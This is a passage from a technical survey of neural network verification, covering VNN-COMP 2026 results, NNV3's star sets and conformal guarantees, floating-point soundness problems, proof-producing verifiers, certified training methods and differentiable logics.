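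Vibecheck combines bound propagation, optimised slopes, zonotopes and other established techniques with a GPU-based branch-and-bound solver that its creators describe as "maybe new". The result is therefore stronger evidence that an AI can implement published methods quickly than that it can invent better ones. Bak is also an experienced verifier developer and a VNN-COMP organiser, so he knew what a competitive tool needed. Even so, the result suggests that writing a fast verifier now takes far less labour than it did.

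### How large a network can be

Here are α,β-CROWN's results on eight of the 2026 benchmarks, in rough order of network size. "Open" means the tool gave no answer in time.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Refuted | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
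| CIFAR-100 pictures | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet pictures | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| Image generators | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

VGG-16, a well-known network for labelling photographs, is the largest in the competition. Its specifications require that the label stay the same when pixel values change, and they range from changing a single value to changing all of them. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 instances, with an average of 20 minutes allowed for each. Vibecheck proved 16, and PyRAT and NeuralSAT proved 15 each. Each proof establishes local robustness around one photograph, so a new photograph requires a new proof.

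The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. Some of the lattice networks have tens of millions of parameters but only two inputs, so a verifier can cut the input range into small pieces. The image generators also have few inputs. They produce a picture of a road from five numbers, one of which sets the distance to the vehicle ahead. A second part of the network then estimates that distance from the picture, and the specification requires the two distances to agree.

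Unstable neurons make verification harder even if the network's behaviour doesn't change. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen demonstrate this with ReluSplitter, a program that rewrites a network so that it computes the same function with more unstable neurons. They use it to make old benchmarks difficult again.

How hard a network is to verify also depends on the type of calculation it performs. Transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, use a mechanism called attention, which multiplies varying quantities together and is harder to enclose between lines than a ReLU. The α,β-CROWN team shrank the vision transformers in its benchmark to two or three layers with three attention heads each, and allowed each pixel to change by at most one brightness level out of 255. The tool still left 77 of 200 instances open, even though the larger of these transformers has only about 1/1,800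 as many parameters as VGG-16. The team had also removed instances that were easy to prove, so the benchmark is harder than a random sample would be.

ACT, which finished tenth overall, reported proofs for all 200 transformer instances. Ladner and colleagues do not explain this result. The benchmark's designers had excluded almost every instance with a known counterexample, so a false proof would probably go unnoticed, and it would be premature to treat the benchmark as solved.

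On the traffic-sign networks, whose weights are mostly limited to +1 and −1, the tools found counterexamples but proved no properties. They also found only counterexamples on the aerospace benchmark, which has the most inputs (1.2 million). Finding one bad input for a large network can be much easier than proving that none exists.

Verifiers can still run out of time even on networks of moderate size. Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness properties of six image classifiers trained to be easier to verify. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per property, 2,994 runs (about 5%) timed out. For one of the wider networks, 14% did.

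### New kinds of network and property

NNV3, the September 2026 version of NNV, extends verification to more kinds of network. The tool represents a set of values as a star set, which consists of a centre c, directions v₁ to vₘ, and linear constraints on how far one may move in each direction:

x = c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ, with Pα ≤ q.

The coefficients α₁ to αₘ are unrelated to the slopes in α-CROWN. A zonotope also has a centre and directions, but its coefficients vary independently. A star set can link them through P and q, so it can describe the possible outputs of a ReLU more tightly. For a video, c is the original clip and each v is a possible change to it. When the weights are uncertain, the directions come from the weights instead of the inputs.

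In the video test, each clip had four frames showing a handwritten digit. At each of three noise levels, NNV3 proved the classifier robust on 7 of 10 clips and could not decide the other three. Tumlin and colleagues describe this as the first such certification for video classifiers that process space and time together. Verifying longer or larger clips requires more directions, and therefore more memory and time.

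Another test checked whether a digit classifier would keep its answers if its weights changed slightly, as happens when engineers store them with fewer bits. With one layer's weights allowed to shift by 0.2% of their range, about the rounding error of 8-bit storage, NNV3 proved that the answer would stay the same for 69 of 100 images, compared with 13 for an earlier method. The test changed only one layer at a time and did not model the arithmetic of a low-precision chip.

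NNV3 also handles graph neural networks, which work on linked objects such as the nodes of a power grid. Tumlin and colleagues tested three designs of these networks on a standard 24-node grid, checking whether predicted voltages stayed within limits when the power values varied.

The fairness test of NNV3 used census data and two classifiers, one with 24 hidden neurons and one with 50. NNV3 proved that changing only a person's sensitive attribute would not change the prediction for 89% of people with the smaller network and 87% with the larger. When the other attributes could also vary by up to 0.10, the proportions fell to 22% and 27%.

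These are small demonstrations, which Tumlin and colleagues present as tests of feasibility. NNV3 does not yet support attention or models that generate their output piece by piece, as language models do.

### What a probabilistic guarantee gives up

For networks too large for its usual method, NNV3 offers a guarantee based on conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses a sample of past errors to set limits on future ones. It works roughly as follows:

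1. Draw random inputs from the permitted region and run the network on them.
2. Train a simpler model to imitate the network's outputs.
3. Draw a fresh sample, called the calibration set, and measure how far the simpler model is from the network on each input.
4. Choose an error near the top of that list and enlarge the simpler model's output set by that amount.
5. Check whether the enlarged set contains any forbidden output.

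The running time depends mainly on how long the network takes to run and on the number of samples and output constraints. The number of unstable neurons and the network's design don't matter.

In exchange, the enlarged set may leave out some real outputs. Tumlin and colleagues aim for 99.9% coverage with 99.9% confidence. This means that a new random input has at least a 99.9% chance of producing an output inside the set, and that at most one calibration set in a thousand would fall short of that coverage.

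Tumlin and colleagues report 9,230 calibration samples, and a short calculation shows where that number comes from. If the tool uses the largest of m errors as its limit, coverage is too low only when all m samples miss the worst 0.1% of inputs. This happens with probability 0.999ᵐ, which drops below one in a thousand at m = 6,905. If the tool uses the second-largest error instead, the same kind of calculation gives 9,230.

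This guarantee is weakest against rare failures. For example, a network with one input between −1 and 1 might fail only within an interval 0.0002 wide. A uniformly random input has a 1 in 10,000 chance of landing there, so a set that leaves out those failures can still have 99.9% coverage. There is a 40% chance that 9,230 samples would all miss the interval, whereas an ordinary proof would have to account for those inputs.

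A probabilistic guarantee is less useful against an attacker, because it assumes that inputs come from the distribution used for sampling. Attackers choose their inputs deliberately, and adversarial examples may occupy so little of the permitted region that random sampling almost never finds one. The guarantee is more useful against random noise, provided that the sampled noise resembles the noise the system will actually encounter. If one step of an analysis is probabilistic, the final verdict is too.

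Tumlin and colleagues tried the method on three properties of a small object detector whose benchmark has 72 instances. All three passed, each in about two minutes. In VNN-COMP 2026, α,β-CROWN proved 66 of the same 72 instances without sampling, so most of that benchmark does not need conformal prediction's weaker guarantee. The argument for conformal prediction depends on networks that such tools cannot verify.

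VNN-COMP's totals combine proofs with "holds" verdicts that are not proven. NNV and its Python successor, n2v, include conformal prediction among their methods, and SobolBox's developer says its "holds" verdicts are unsound. An unproven "holds" verdict from any of these tools can earn the same 10 points as a proof, as long as nobody produces a counterexample.

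## Can the results of neural network verifiers be trusted?

When a verifier reports a violation, anyone can check this by running the network on the counterexample. There is no such simple check when it reports that a property holds, and most verifiers supply no evidence beyond the verdict itself. An engineer who relies on that verdict has to trust both the program and its arithmetic.

The verifier may have a bug. Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, note that verification algorithms are sound in theory but that implementing them sometimes introduces errors. The arithmetic is a subtler problem, because it can mean that a correct proof does not hold for the network people actually run.

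### Rounding

Most proofs treat a network's numbers as real numbers, with unlimited digits, but computers use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits (about seven in the common 32-bit format). Computers round after each operation, so the result can depend on the order of the operations.

Imagine a computer that keeps only three significant digits, and a network whose last step is the sum

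y = 1 + 0.006 + 0.006 − 0.012.

Suppose y = 1 + 0.006 + 0.006 − 0.012, and a computer rounds every result to three significant digits. The exact answer is 1, so the property y ≤ 1 holds. Adding from left to right, the computer rounds 1.006 to 1.01, then 1.016 to 1.02, and finally 1.008 to 1.01, which violates the property. A second computer that adds the three small numbers first gets 0, then 1, and finds no violation. Rounding can also hide a real violation. The exact value of 1 + 0.004 + 0.004 is 1.008, but the first computer gets 1.00 because it rounds down after each addition.

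Real machines can compute slightly different outputs for the same network. *TAO* (2025) attributes the differences to varying orders of addition, software that merges several operations into one, and changes in how the machine schedules its work. The differences are tiny, so they matter only when an output lies very close to the limit in the specification.

An attacker can exploit floating-point errors that make a verifier's results wrong. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) searched efficiently for inputs that disproved a complete verifier's claim that a trained network was robust. They also built networks whose architecture and weights made an incomplete verifier return wrong results. The second attack would matter to a buyer who does not trust the network's supplier.

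The verifier rounds its own calculations too. Developers can compensate by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up, which keeps the bounds valid for the exact, real-number network. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) calls such a verifier theoretically sound but shows that it may still miss outputs that the deployed network can produce. The researchers knew of no verifier that avoided this problem and did not offer a solution. They expect that avoiding it would require strong assumptions about the deployment environment. For example, if the environment always performs the same operations in the same order, the verifier could calculate its bounds in that order, using the same precision and rounding rules.

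PyRAT's developers claim floating-point soundness. In 2026 they limited the claim to CPUs, although PyRAT ran on a GPU machine in that year's competition.

A simpler precaution is to prove a slightly stronger property. If rounding can never move an output by more than 0.001, a proof of y ≤ 1.499 for the exact network guarantees y ≤ 1.5 for the deployed one. Justifying the 0.001 is difficult. *TAO*, a protocol for checking results computed on someone else's hardware, combines worst-case error limits with tighter thresholds based on measured errors, but only the worst-case limits could support a proof.

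### Wrong answers in VNN-COMP

In 2025 the competition's organisers noticed for the first time that some counterexamples worked on one machine and failed on another. They published two sets of results. In the first, they accepted a counterexample only if it violated the property with no tolerance when they ran it themselves, while in the second they allowed a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. The table gives both sets for the regular track. "Wrong" includes claims of a violation without a valid counterexample.

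| Tool | Wrong, exact | Wrong, with tolerance | "Holds" credited, exact | "Holds" credited, with tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 1,122 | 740 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 926 | 908 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 747 | 728 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 1,382 | 1,370 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 1,074 | 1,072 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 1,493 | 1,493 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 810 | 810 |

The tolerance raises the number of errors because it applies only to claimed violations. Suppose the property is y ≤ 1 and a tool submits an input for which y = 0.9999995 as a counterexample. The exact rule rejects it, but the tolerant rule accepts it. Every tool that answered "holds" is then marked wrong, even though it may have been right about the original property. The table is consistent with this explanation, because each tool's credited "holds" verdicts fall by exactly as much as its errors rise. Kaulen and colleagues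 do not explain why no tool gained credit for additional counterexamples. The penalty for one error cancels the points from 15 correct answers, so the tolerance was enough to drop NNV from fifth place to sixth, behind nnenum.

SobolBox accounts for most of the errors because it samples inputs, searches around the most extreme outputs, and treats the range it has found as the full range without proving it. This under-approximation may leave out real outputs, so a "holds" verdict from SobolBox is an informed guess. The tolerance overturned about a third of these verdicts, compared with at most 2.5% of the "holds" verdicts from the other tools.

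Even the exact counts may be too low. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* that the competition assumes a property is true if no tool finds a counterexample.

For 2026 the organisers changed how they check counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues explain that a tolerance on the specification changes the problem, so that one tool could correctly prove the original property while another correctly refuted the relaxed one. The input must now satisfy the specification exactly. The organisers run it through a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for executing networks, on the CPU of the machine the team chose. There are three possible outcomes:

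- If the output violates the property exactly, the tool earns full points and any tool that answered "holds" is wrong.
- If the output misses a violation by no more than 10⁻⁴, the tool still earns full points, but the counterexample does not count against anyone else.
- Otherwise the answer is wrong.

This rule protects a tool that has proved a true property when a rival reports an input that comes close to violating it but does not. It does not settle borderline cases definitively, because the reference run also uses floating-point arithmetic. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the rule makes such verdicts reproducible for the competition, but that they still depend on one particular implementation.

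Under the new rules, Agate had 955 wrong answers, NeuralSAT 94, nnenum 58, SuperSimple 14, ACT 10, SobolBox 2, and CORA and α,β-CROWN 1 each. Agate was an early version of a new tool, and its developer reports that a last-minute bug made its counterexamples invalid. NeuralSAT's errors are more worrying because it finished fourth and about 3% of its answers were wrong. The organisers list the same version of NeuralSAT's code for both years. If that is correct, the new rules or benchmarks must have exposed existing errors in the code. Because the conditions changed, the two years' totals also can't show whether verifiers are becoming more reliable.

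### Saying which arithmetic is meant

Some disagreements arise because nobody has specified whether a question is about real numbers or floating-point numbers. VNN-LIB, the language in which VNN-COMP's specifications are written, originally provided no way to specify this. Version 1.0 also lacked an official grammar, so different tools accepted slightly different variants of the language. It allowed only one network per question, so to compare two networks, engineers had to merge them into a single file, which was not the file they would deploy.

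*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) provides a formal grammar and a precise mathematical meaning for each question. In the new version, a question can refer to several networks, and the user declares a number type, such as 32-bit floating point, for every input and output. The researchers wrote the whole standard in Agda, a proof assistant, to check that it is consistent.

The standard still relies on a separate file to define the network, and that file's format, ONNX, has no formal semantics. A working group has been writing semantics for a safety-related subset of ONNX since 2024 but has not announced a release date. Roy and colleagues work around this by specifying what any network format must supply, including its number types and the exact function that each network computes. That function is easy to state if the network is interpreted over the real numbers. But a machine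 that changes its order of addition from run to run doesn't compute a single function, so declaring a 32-bit type would not by itself settle the borderline cases in VNN-COMP.

Developers have adopted VNN-LIB 2.0 quickly. In 2026 every benchmark in the regular track had a 2.0 version, and the tools could read most of them. The organisers want to drop version 1.0 in 2027.

### Problems with known answers

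Another way to catch a faulty verifier is to give it questions with known answers. Edoardo Manino designed SAT ReLU, a benchmark of logical formulas turned into networks, for this purpose. Half of the formulas have a solution and half do not.

In one construction that matches his description, each input stands for a variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For the condition "a or b or not c", one neuron computes ReLU(c − a − b), which is 1 if the condition fails and 0 if it is met. The first output is 1 minus the sum of these neurons, so it reaches 1 only when every condition is met. But an input could also be 0.5, which is neither true nor false. The second output therefore sums ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) over all variables x. Each term is zero when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. A counterexample must make the first output at least 1 while keeping the second at or below 0.

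SoundnessBench, from the α,β-CROWN team, tests verifiers for false proofs. It contains networks with built-in counterexamples that ordinary attacks struggle to find. In 2025 all of its properties were false, so a verdict of "holds" probably meant the verifier had a bug.

Troxell and colleagues took the opposite approach and generated 225 problems in which the network is robust by design. One of their methods puts this function in front of another network:

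t + ReLU(a − x) + ReLU(x − b).

For any x between a and b, both ReLUs are zero and the result is t. The second network always receives the same input, so its answer cannot change, however large and complicated the network is. Another method uses an optimisation program to find the smallest change that would alter a network's answer, then allows changes up to 99.9% of that size.

Troxell and colleagues gave five verifiers ten minutes per problem on a 32-core server. Of the 225 problems, α,β-CROWN solved 193, NeuralSAT 188, PyRAT 160, Marabou (which is based on SMT solving) 122 and nnenum 105. Many failures were timeouts or unsupported networks, but several verifiers also reported violations that could not exist, including on problems set at 99.9% of the exact limit. Troxell and colleagues attribute many of these false alarms to numerical tolerances. The optimisation program that set the limit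 probably relied on floating-point arithmetic too, but its rounding error should normally be much smaller than the 0.1% gap.

They found a more dangerous error when they made properties false by setting the permitted change above the exact limit. One popular verifier mishandled specifications containing "or" and declared some of these false properties proved. Its developers have since fixed the bug.

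In both 2025 and 2026, VNN-COMP's organisers said they would explore using known answers in the scoring. That would catch some false proofs that no rival can refute. But as Dijkstra remarked about testing, passing these tests does not show that a verifier has no bugs.

### Proofs that a small program can check

The most thorough remedy is for the verifier to output a proof with each "holds" verdict. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) explains that verifiers are generally too complex to be verified themselves, but a separate program that checks their proofs can be simple. Users then need to trust only the checker.

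The two-neuron network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1, shows what such a proof contains. The property is again y ≤ 1.5, and the verifier again splits the problem at x = 0. When x ≥ 0, a counterexample would have to satisfy

x ≤ 1, y − x ≤ 0 and −y ≤ −1.5.

Adding the three inequalities gives 0 ≤ −0.5, which is impossible. When x ≤ 0, the first two become −x ≤ 1 and y + x ≤ 0, and the sum is the same.

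In larger problems, the verifier usually has to multiply each inequality by some non-negative number before adding them. Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution. Finding them requires a solver, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) proves that checking time grows only in proportion to the number of non-zero coefficients and the length of the numbers. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes storing the multipliers as exact fractions. If rounding leads the solver to the wrong multipliers, the checker rejects the proof.

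A complete proof is a tree that branches wherever the verifier split the problem. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) describes how a checker works through it:

1. It confirms that the top of the tree matches the original network and specification.
2. It follows each branch down to the end.
3. On the way, it checks that any intermediate results, called lemmas, follow from a short list of permitted rules.
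4. At the end of each branch, it checks that the inequalities contradict each other.

If the last check fails, perhaps because of a rounding error, the user gets a warning. A slower solver that produces its own proofs can then replace the faulty part.

The main drawback of these proofs is their size. The proof tree grows with the number of splits, and splitting every branch 20 times would produce more than a million leaves, each with its own multipliers. Elboher and colleagues report that storing proofs greatly increases a verifier's memory use. The verifier also runs more slowly because it has to switch off any optimisation that the proof format cannot describe.

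*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes a way to find and remove stored lemmas that the final proof never uses. This made proofs substantially smaller on several benchmarks and typically added 7% to 20% to the verifier's running time. That figure excludes the time spent producing the proof.

Proof production also works for fewer kinds of network than verification does. Marabou can produce proofs for several piecewise-linear activation functions, such as ReLU. Elboher and colleagues want to produce proofs for larger networks by simplifying the networks first, much as Pulina and Tacchella did in 2010. CORA would merge neurons that have similar bounds and add an interval to account for the error. Marabou would then prove the property for the smaller network, and a second proof would show that the smaller network over-approximates the original. To save time, the verifier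 would produce proofs only after establishing that the property holds. In 2025 this was a design, with its evaluation left to future work.

The checker has to be reliable too. Marabou's original checker is part of Marabou itself. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) presents a replacement written in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover. The new checker uses exact arithmetic and runs more slowly than the original, and it had not been fully verified when the paper was published. A small trusted program can also be wrong, as an error in Lean's kernel showed in 2026.

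Exact multipliers prove a property of the network as computed with real numbers. A deployed network uses floating-point numbers and rounds its results, so even with a perfect checker, the proof needs a safety margin or a model of the hardware to cover the deployed network.

VNN-COMP does not yet require proofs for "holds" verdicts. Its organisers called such a requirement a longer-term goal in both 2025 and 2026, citing growing research on the subject, including a method from NeuralSAT's developers. Requiring proofs now would probably exclude many of the networks in the competition and some of the techniques that make the leading tools fast.

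## How is verification being built into the training of neural networks?

Two networks of the same design can be about equally hard to fool but differ greatly in how hard they are to verify. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, trained such a pair on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They trained the first network only to resist attacks. It still labelled 72% of the test pictures correctly when an automated set of attacks could change every pixel by up to 2 of its 255 brightness levels, but the verification tool α,β-CROWN verified none of the first ten pictures within its 1,000-second limit. They trained the second network with verification in mind. It labelled 68% of the pictures correctly under the same attacks, and α,β-CROWN proved that no change of that size could alter the label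 on 65%.

Because of results like this, many researchers no longer treat the trained network as fixed. In *Position* (2025), Singh and Chawla listed guiding a model's updates during training as one of three uses of formal methods in AI safety, along with proving properties of trained models and explaining how they work.

### Training against the worst case

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong its outputs are. For a network f and a picture x with correct label y, the ordinary loss is L(f(x), y). Training for robustness would ideally reduce the largest loss at any input within a distance ε of x, but computing that loss exactly is as hard as verification. Adversarial training runs an attack and reduces the loss at the worst input the attack finds, which may be lower than the largest loss. Certified training reduces an upper bound on the largest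 loss.

Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, trace the basic objective to work by Sven Gowal and colleagues in 2019:

κ·L(f(x), y) + (1 − κ)·L(worst-case bound, y), with κ between 0 and 1.

The first term of the loss rewards the network for labelling the original picture correctly. The second term uses interval arithmetic over the whole region around the picture to find a lower bound on the correct label's score and an upper bound on every other score. It is then calculated from these pessimistic scores as if the network had produced them.

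Suppose there are two labels and the correct one leads by 2 points on the original picture, but the intervals only guarantee a lead of −0.5 across the region. The usual loss for two labels is log(1 + e^(−lead)), so the first term's loss is 0.13 and the second's is 0.97. With κ = ½, the total is 0.55. If training raises the guaranteed lead above zero, the second loss drops below log 2 (about 0.69) and the network is provably robust around that training picture, though new pictures still need their own proofs after training.

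Starting with the full region makes training unstable. Gowal and colleagues therefore increased the region's size, ε, gradually from zero while lowering κ, the weight on the ordinary loss, from 1 to 0, so that the network learned the task before training shifted to making it provable. Later researchers kept κ fixed because they considered changing it unnecessary. Kaulen and colleagues found that changing κ matters a great deal, and that the best networks often came from giving the ordinary loss more weight, for longer, than earlier work had.

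### Why loose bounds can train better than tight ones

Interval arithmetic gives some of the loosest bounds available, yet the best certified training methods for ReLU networks rely on it. Training with tighter bounds usually gives worse results.

One explanation, which Melis and colleagues credit to Jovanović and colleagues, is that tighter bounds can change abruptly as the weights change. Some methods put a line of slope 0 or 1 under each ReLU, choosing 1 if the neuron's input range extends further above zero than below. For a range of [−1, 0.99], the slope is 0 and the lower bound on the output is 0. If a tiny change in a weight moves the range to [−1, 1.01], the slope becomes 1 and the bound falls to −1, while the interval bound stays at 0. Gradient descent improves a network in small steps and works poorly with such jumps.

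The network also adapts to the bound used in training. A weight w multiplies an interval's width by |w|, so intervals are loosest when large positive and negative contributions cancel. Training against interval bounds penalises this cancellation, and the network learns to rely on it less. Intervals are then much closer to exact on that network, though they would be useless on an ordinary one. Mao and colleagues found this tightening in networks trained with interval bounds, but not in networks trained with other bounds.

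Training a network to have tight interval bounds also makes it less accurate, because it rules out weights that would have helped with the task. Recent methods therefore relax this constraint. MTL-IBP combines the interval loss with the loss from an adversarial attack, weighted by α and 1 − α. SABR computes interval bounds only for a small box around the worst input an attack finds. In both methods the training loss may be lower than the true worst-case loss, so even a very low loss doesn't prove that the network is robust, and any guarantee has to come from running a verifier after training.

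AD-CERT, the method Melis and colleagues used for their second network, replaces the attack loss with a comparison between two networks. The network being trained receives an attacked picture and has to match the probabilities that the first, attack-trained network gives for the clean version. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, they tried eight values of α between 0.05 and 0.0005. Ordinary accuracy rose as the weight on the interval loss fell. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then fell sharply.

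### What the guarantee costs

Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures for which a verifier proves that the network gives the correct label throughout the region. The table compares AD-CERT networks with the attack-trained networks they learned from. ε is the largest permitted change to a pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, and all other figures are percentages. MNIST is the set of handwritten digits.

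| Pictures | ε | Attack-trained: ordinary accuracy | AD-CERT: ordinary accuracy | AD-CERT: accuracy under attack | AD-CERT: certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 99.5 | 99.3 | 98.6 | 98.5 |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 99.4 | 98.9 | 94.6 | 94.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 88.7 | 79.2 | 68.4 | 65.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 73.6 | 53.7 | 36.7 | 35.8 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 1/255 | 46.8 | 40.1 | 31.1 | 28.2 |

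Training networks to be provably robust barely reduces their accuracy on digits. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, it lowers ordinary accuracy by 20 points compared with adversarial training, and the proofs still cover only about 36% of images. The full loss is larger because adversarial training had already reduced accuracy, as the drop from 88.7% to 73.6% on the same images suggests.

A better verifier could raise these networks' certified accuracy by at most 3.3 points, because certified accuracy cannot exceed accuracy under attack and 3.3 points is the largest gap between the two in the table. Any larger improvement would have to come from training.

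Comparisons between training methods are less reliable than their precise figures suggest, because careful tuning of an older method can matter more than using a new one. Kaulen and colleagues gave each method 300 training runs with different settings and kept the best trade-offs between ordinary and certified accuracy. After this tuning, MTL-IBP, which dates from 2024, reached 39.8% ordinary and 30.5% certified accuracy on Tiny ImageNet. Its certified accuracy was over two percentage points higher than AD-CERT's, with almost the same ordinary accuracy.

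The published figures are probably also too high. Kaulen and colleagues chose settings by their results on the test images, a common practice in the field that they call "clearly problematic". When they used separate images to choose settings, the trade-offs on CIFAR-10 were almost always worse.

Interval-based training has improved little at larger values of ε. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, the 2019 method certifies 35.4% of images when well tuned, and AD-CERT certifies 35.8%. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at this ε has stalled, but they do not prove that interval-based training cannot go further. SortNet, which isn't a ReLU network, certifies 40.4% at the same ε with slightly higher ordinary accuracy than AD-CERT, so higher certified accuracy is possible on this task. Its design guarantees that no score changes by more than the largest change to any pixel, so a prediction is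 certified if its score leads every other by more than 2ε. At ε = 2/255, however, SortNet certifies only 56.9%, eight points less than AD-CERT.

### Turning a formula into a loss

Engineers may want to train for properties other than robustness. *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* (Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a network that reads the visible faces of a die from a picture. Opposite faces can never be visible together, so the network should never report both. A differentiable logic translates such a rule into a loss that training can reduce.

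Comparisons are the easy part of translating a rule into a number that can be used in training. *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (2026) gives the example of a rule that a network's output N(x) must stay within δ of its output at a reference input v. One logic translates this into δ − |N(x) − N(v)|, which is positive when the outputs differ by less than δ and negative when the rule fails. Seshia and colleagues called for graded measures of this kind in 2016. Flinkow and colleagues use the opposite sign, so lower values are better and a rule holds when its value is at most zero.

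The words "and" and "or" are harder to translate. Suppose a picture shows a shirt, and the rule is that "shirt" must score at least as high as "sandal" (A) and at least as high as "sneaker" (B). Let a be the sandal score minus the shirt score, and b the sneaker score minus the shirt score. Here are three ways to combine a and b.

| Translation of "A and B" | Both fail: a = 2, b = 1 | Both hold: a = −1, b = −2 |
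|---|---|---|
| The larger value, max(a, b) | 2 | −1 |
| DL2, max(0, a) + max(0, b) | 3 | 0 |
| Quantitative linear logic, log(eᵃ + eᵇ) | 2.31 | −0.69 |

With the larger value, a small change in b makes no difference in either column, so the loss gives no guidance on the sneaker score until the sandal score has improved. DL2, an early logic designed for deep learning, reflects both failures, but its loss is flat once both rules hold. This is a drawback because, to cover every picture in a region, training also uses the loss to search for violations. The search, called an attack, follows the slope of the loss, so a flat loss gives it no direction, even if a violation is close by. The third translation reflects both values in both columns and gives most weight to the worse one.

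No translation of "and" can have every desirable feature. Varnai and Dimarogonas proved in 2020 that no way of combining two real numbers can meet all of these conditions:

- Repetition changes nothing, so "A and A" has the same value as A.
- Grouping does not matter, so "(A and B) and C" equals "A and (B and C)".
- Improving either part always improves the result.

Taking the larger value violates the last condition. Their own proposal, designed for signal temporal logic (STL, a language for properties of signals over time), drops the grouping condition. Quantitative linear logic drops the repetition condition, but in a controlled way. Its general formula for "and" is (1/p)·log(e^(pa) + e^(pb)), where p sets how strongly the formula weights the worse part. Repeating a rule adds (log 2)/p to its value, which is 0.69 for p = 1 and 0.14 for p = 5.

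The name comes from linear logic, which Jean-Yves Girard introduced in the 1980s and which treats statements as resources that one cannot freely copy or discard. This suits losses because adding a penalty twice differs from adding it once. As p grows, "and" approaches the larger value and "or" approaches the smaller. Flinkow and colleagues prove that in this limit the loss is at most zero exactly when the formula is true. *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic* (2026) supplies more of the theory, including a result that what one can prove in the numerical logic converges to what one can prove in an established version of linear logic. These theorems concern how faithfully the loss represents the formula and don't show that a trained network satisfies it.

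### A low loss is not a proof

A network can have a low logical loss and still violate the rule. Translating the rule into a loss can hide a failure when p is finite. If two conditions each miss by 0.1, quantitative linear logic with p = 1 gives "A or B" a value of −0.59, which indicates success although both are false. Even with an exact translation, the loss only reflects the inputs that the attack tried.

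Flinkow and colleagues measured the gap by training digit classifiers with several logics and then checking them with Marabou. The rule was local robustness with ε = 0.2. The table shows percentages averaged over five training runs. "Undecided" means Marabou returned no answer within 30 seconds.

| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Attack found no violation | Proved | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
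| No logic | 97.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gödel fuzzy logic | 97.5 | 94.7 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| STL | 97.7 | 68.5 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| DL2 | 97.1 | 70.4 | 10.4 | 26.4 |
| Quantitative linear logic | 96.1 | 67.7 | 46.0 | 30.0 |

For the networks trained with Gödel logic, which uses the larger-value rule, Marabou refuted more than 99% of the instances it checked and proved none. Yet these networks looked the safest under attack. The attack on each one used the same loss as its training, so a loss with poor gradients weakened both the training and the attack, which made the networks look safer than they were.

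Quantitative linear logic did best on this rule, at 46%, although that figure varied by 23 points from run to run. On pictures of clothes, the proved share of a rule against confusing clothing with footwear was 87%, compared with 31% using DL2. For the dice it was only 15%, compared with 11% using STL. On a simpler robustness rule, without "and" or "or", quantitative linear logic and STL tied at 93%, as expected, because they translate comparisons in the same way.

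For plain robustness, certified training looks far stronger. AD-CERT certified 94% of digits at the larger ε of 0.3, though with different networks and a different verifier. A likely reason is that training with these logics still uses attacks to search for violations, so nothing in it makes the network's bounds tight. However, the logics can be used for rules that have no certified training method yet. Flinkow and colleagues call their experiments "purely demonstrative" and acknowledge that they have no bound linking the loss value to satisfaction of the rule.

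### Learning a safety certificate from counterexamples

Flinkow and colleagues describe their method as part of a cycle in which a network is trained and verified, then retrained with the same formula if the proof fails. Control engineers use a tighter version of this cycle, in which the verifier's counterexamples become training data. They apply it to certificates, which are functions whose existence proves that a machine is stable or safe.

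A Lyapunov function V proves that a system settles down. If the system's state x changes at the rate f(x) and its resting state is 0, V has to satisfy three conditions throughout some region around 0:

1. V(0) = 0.
2. V(x) > 0 for every other state.
3. ∇V(x)·f(x) < 0 for every other state, which means that V falls as the system moves.

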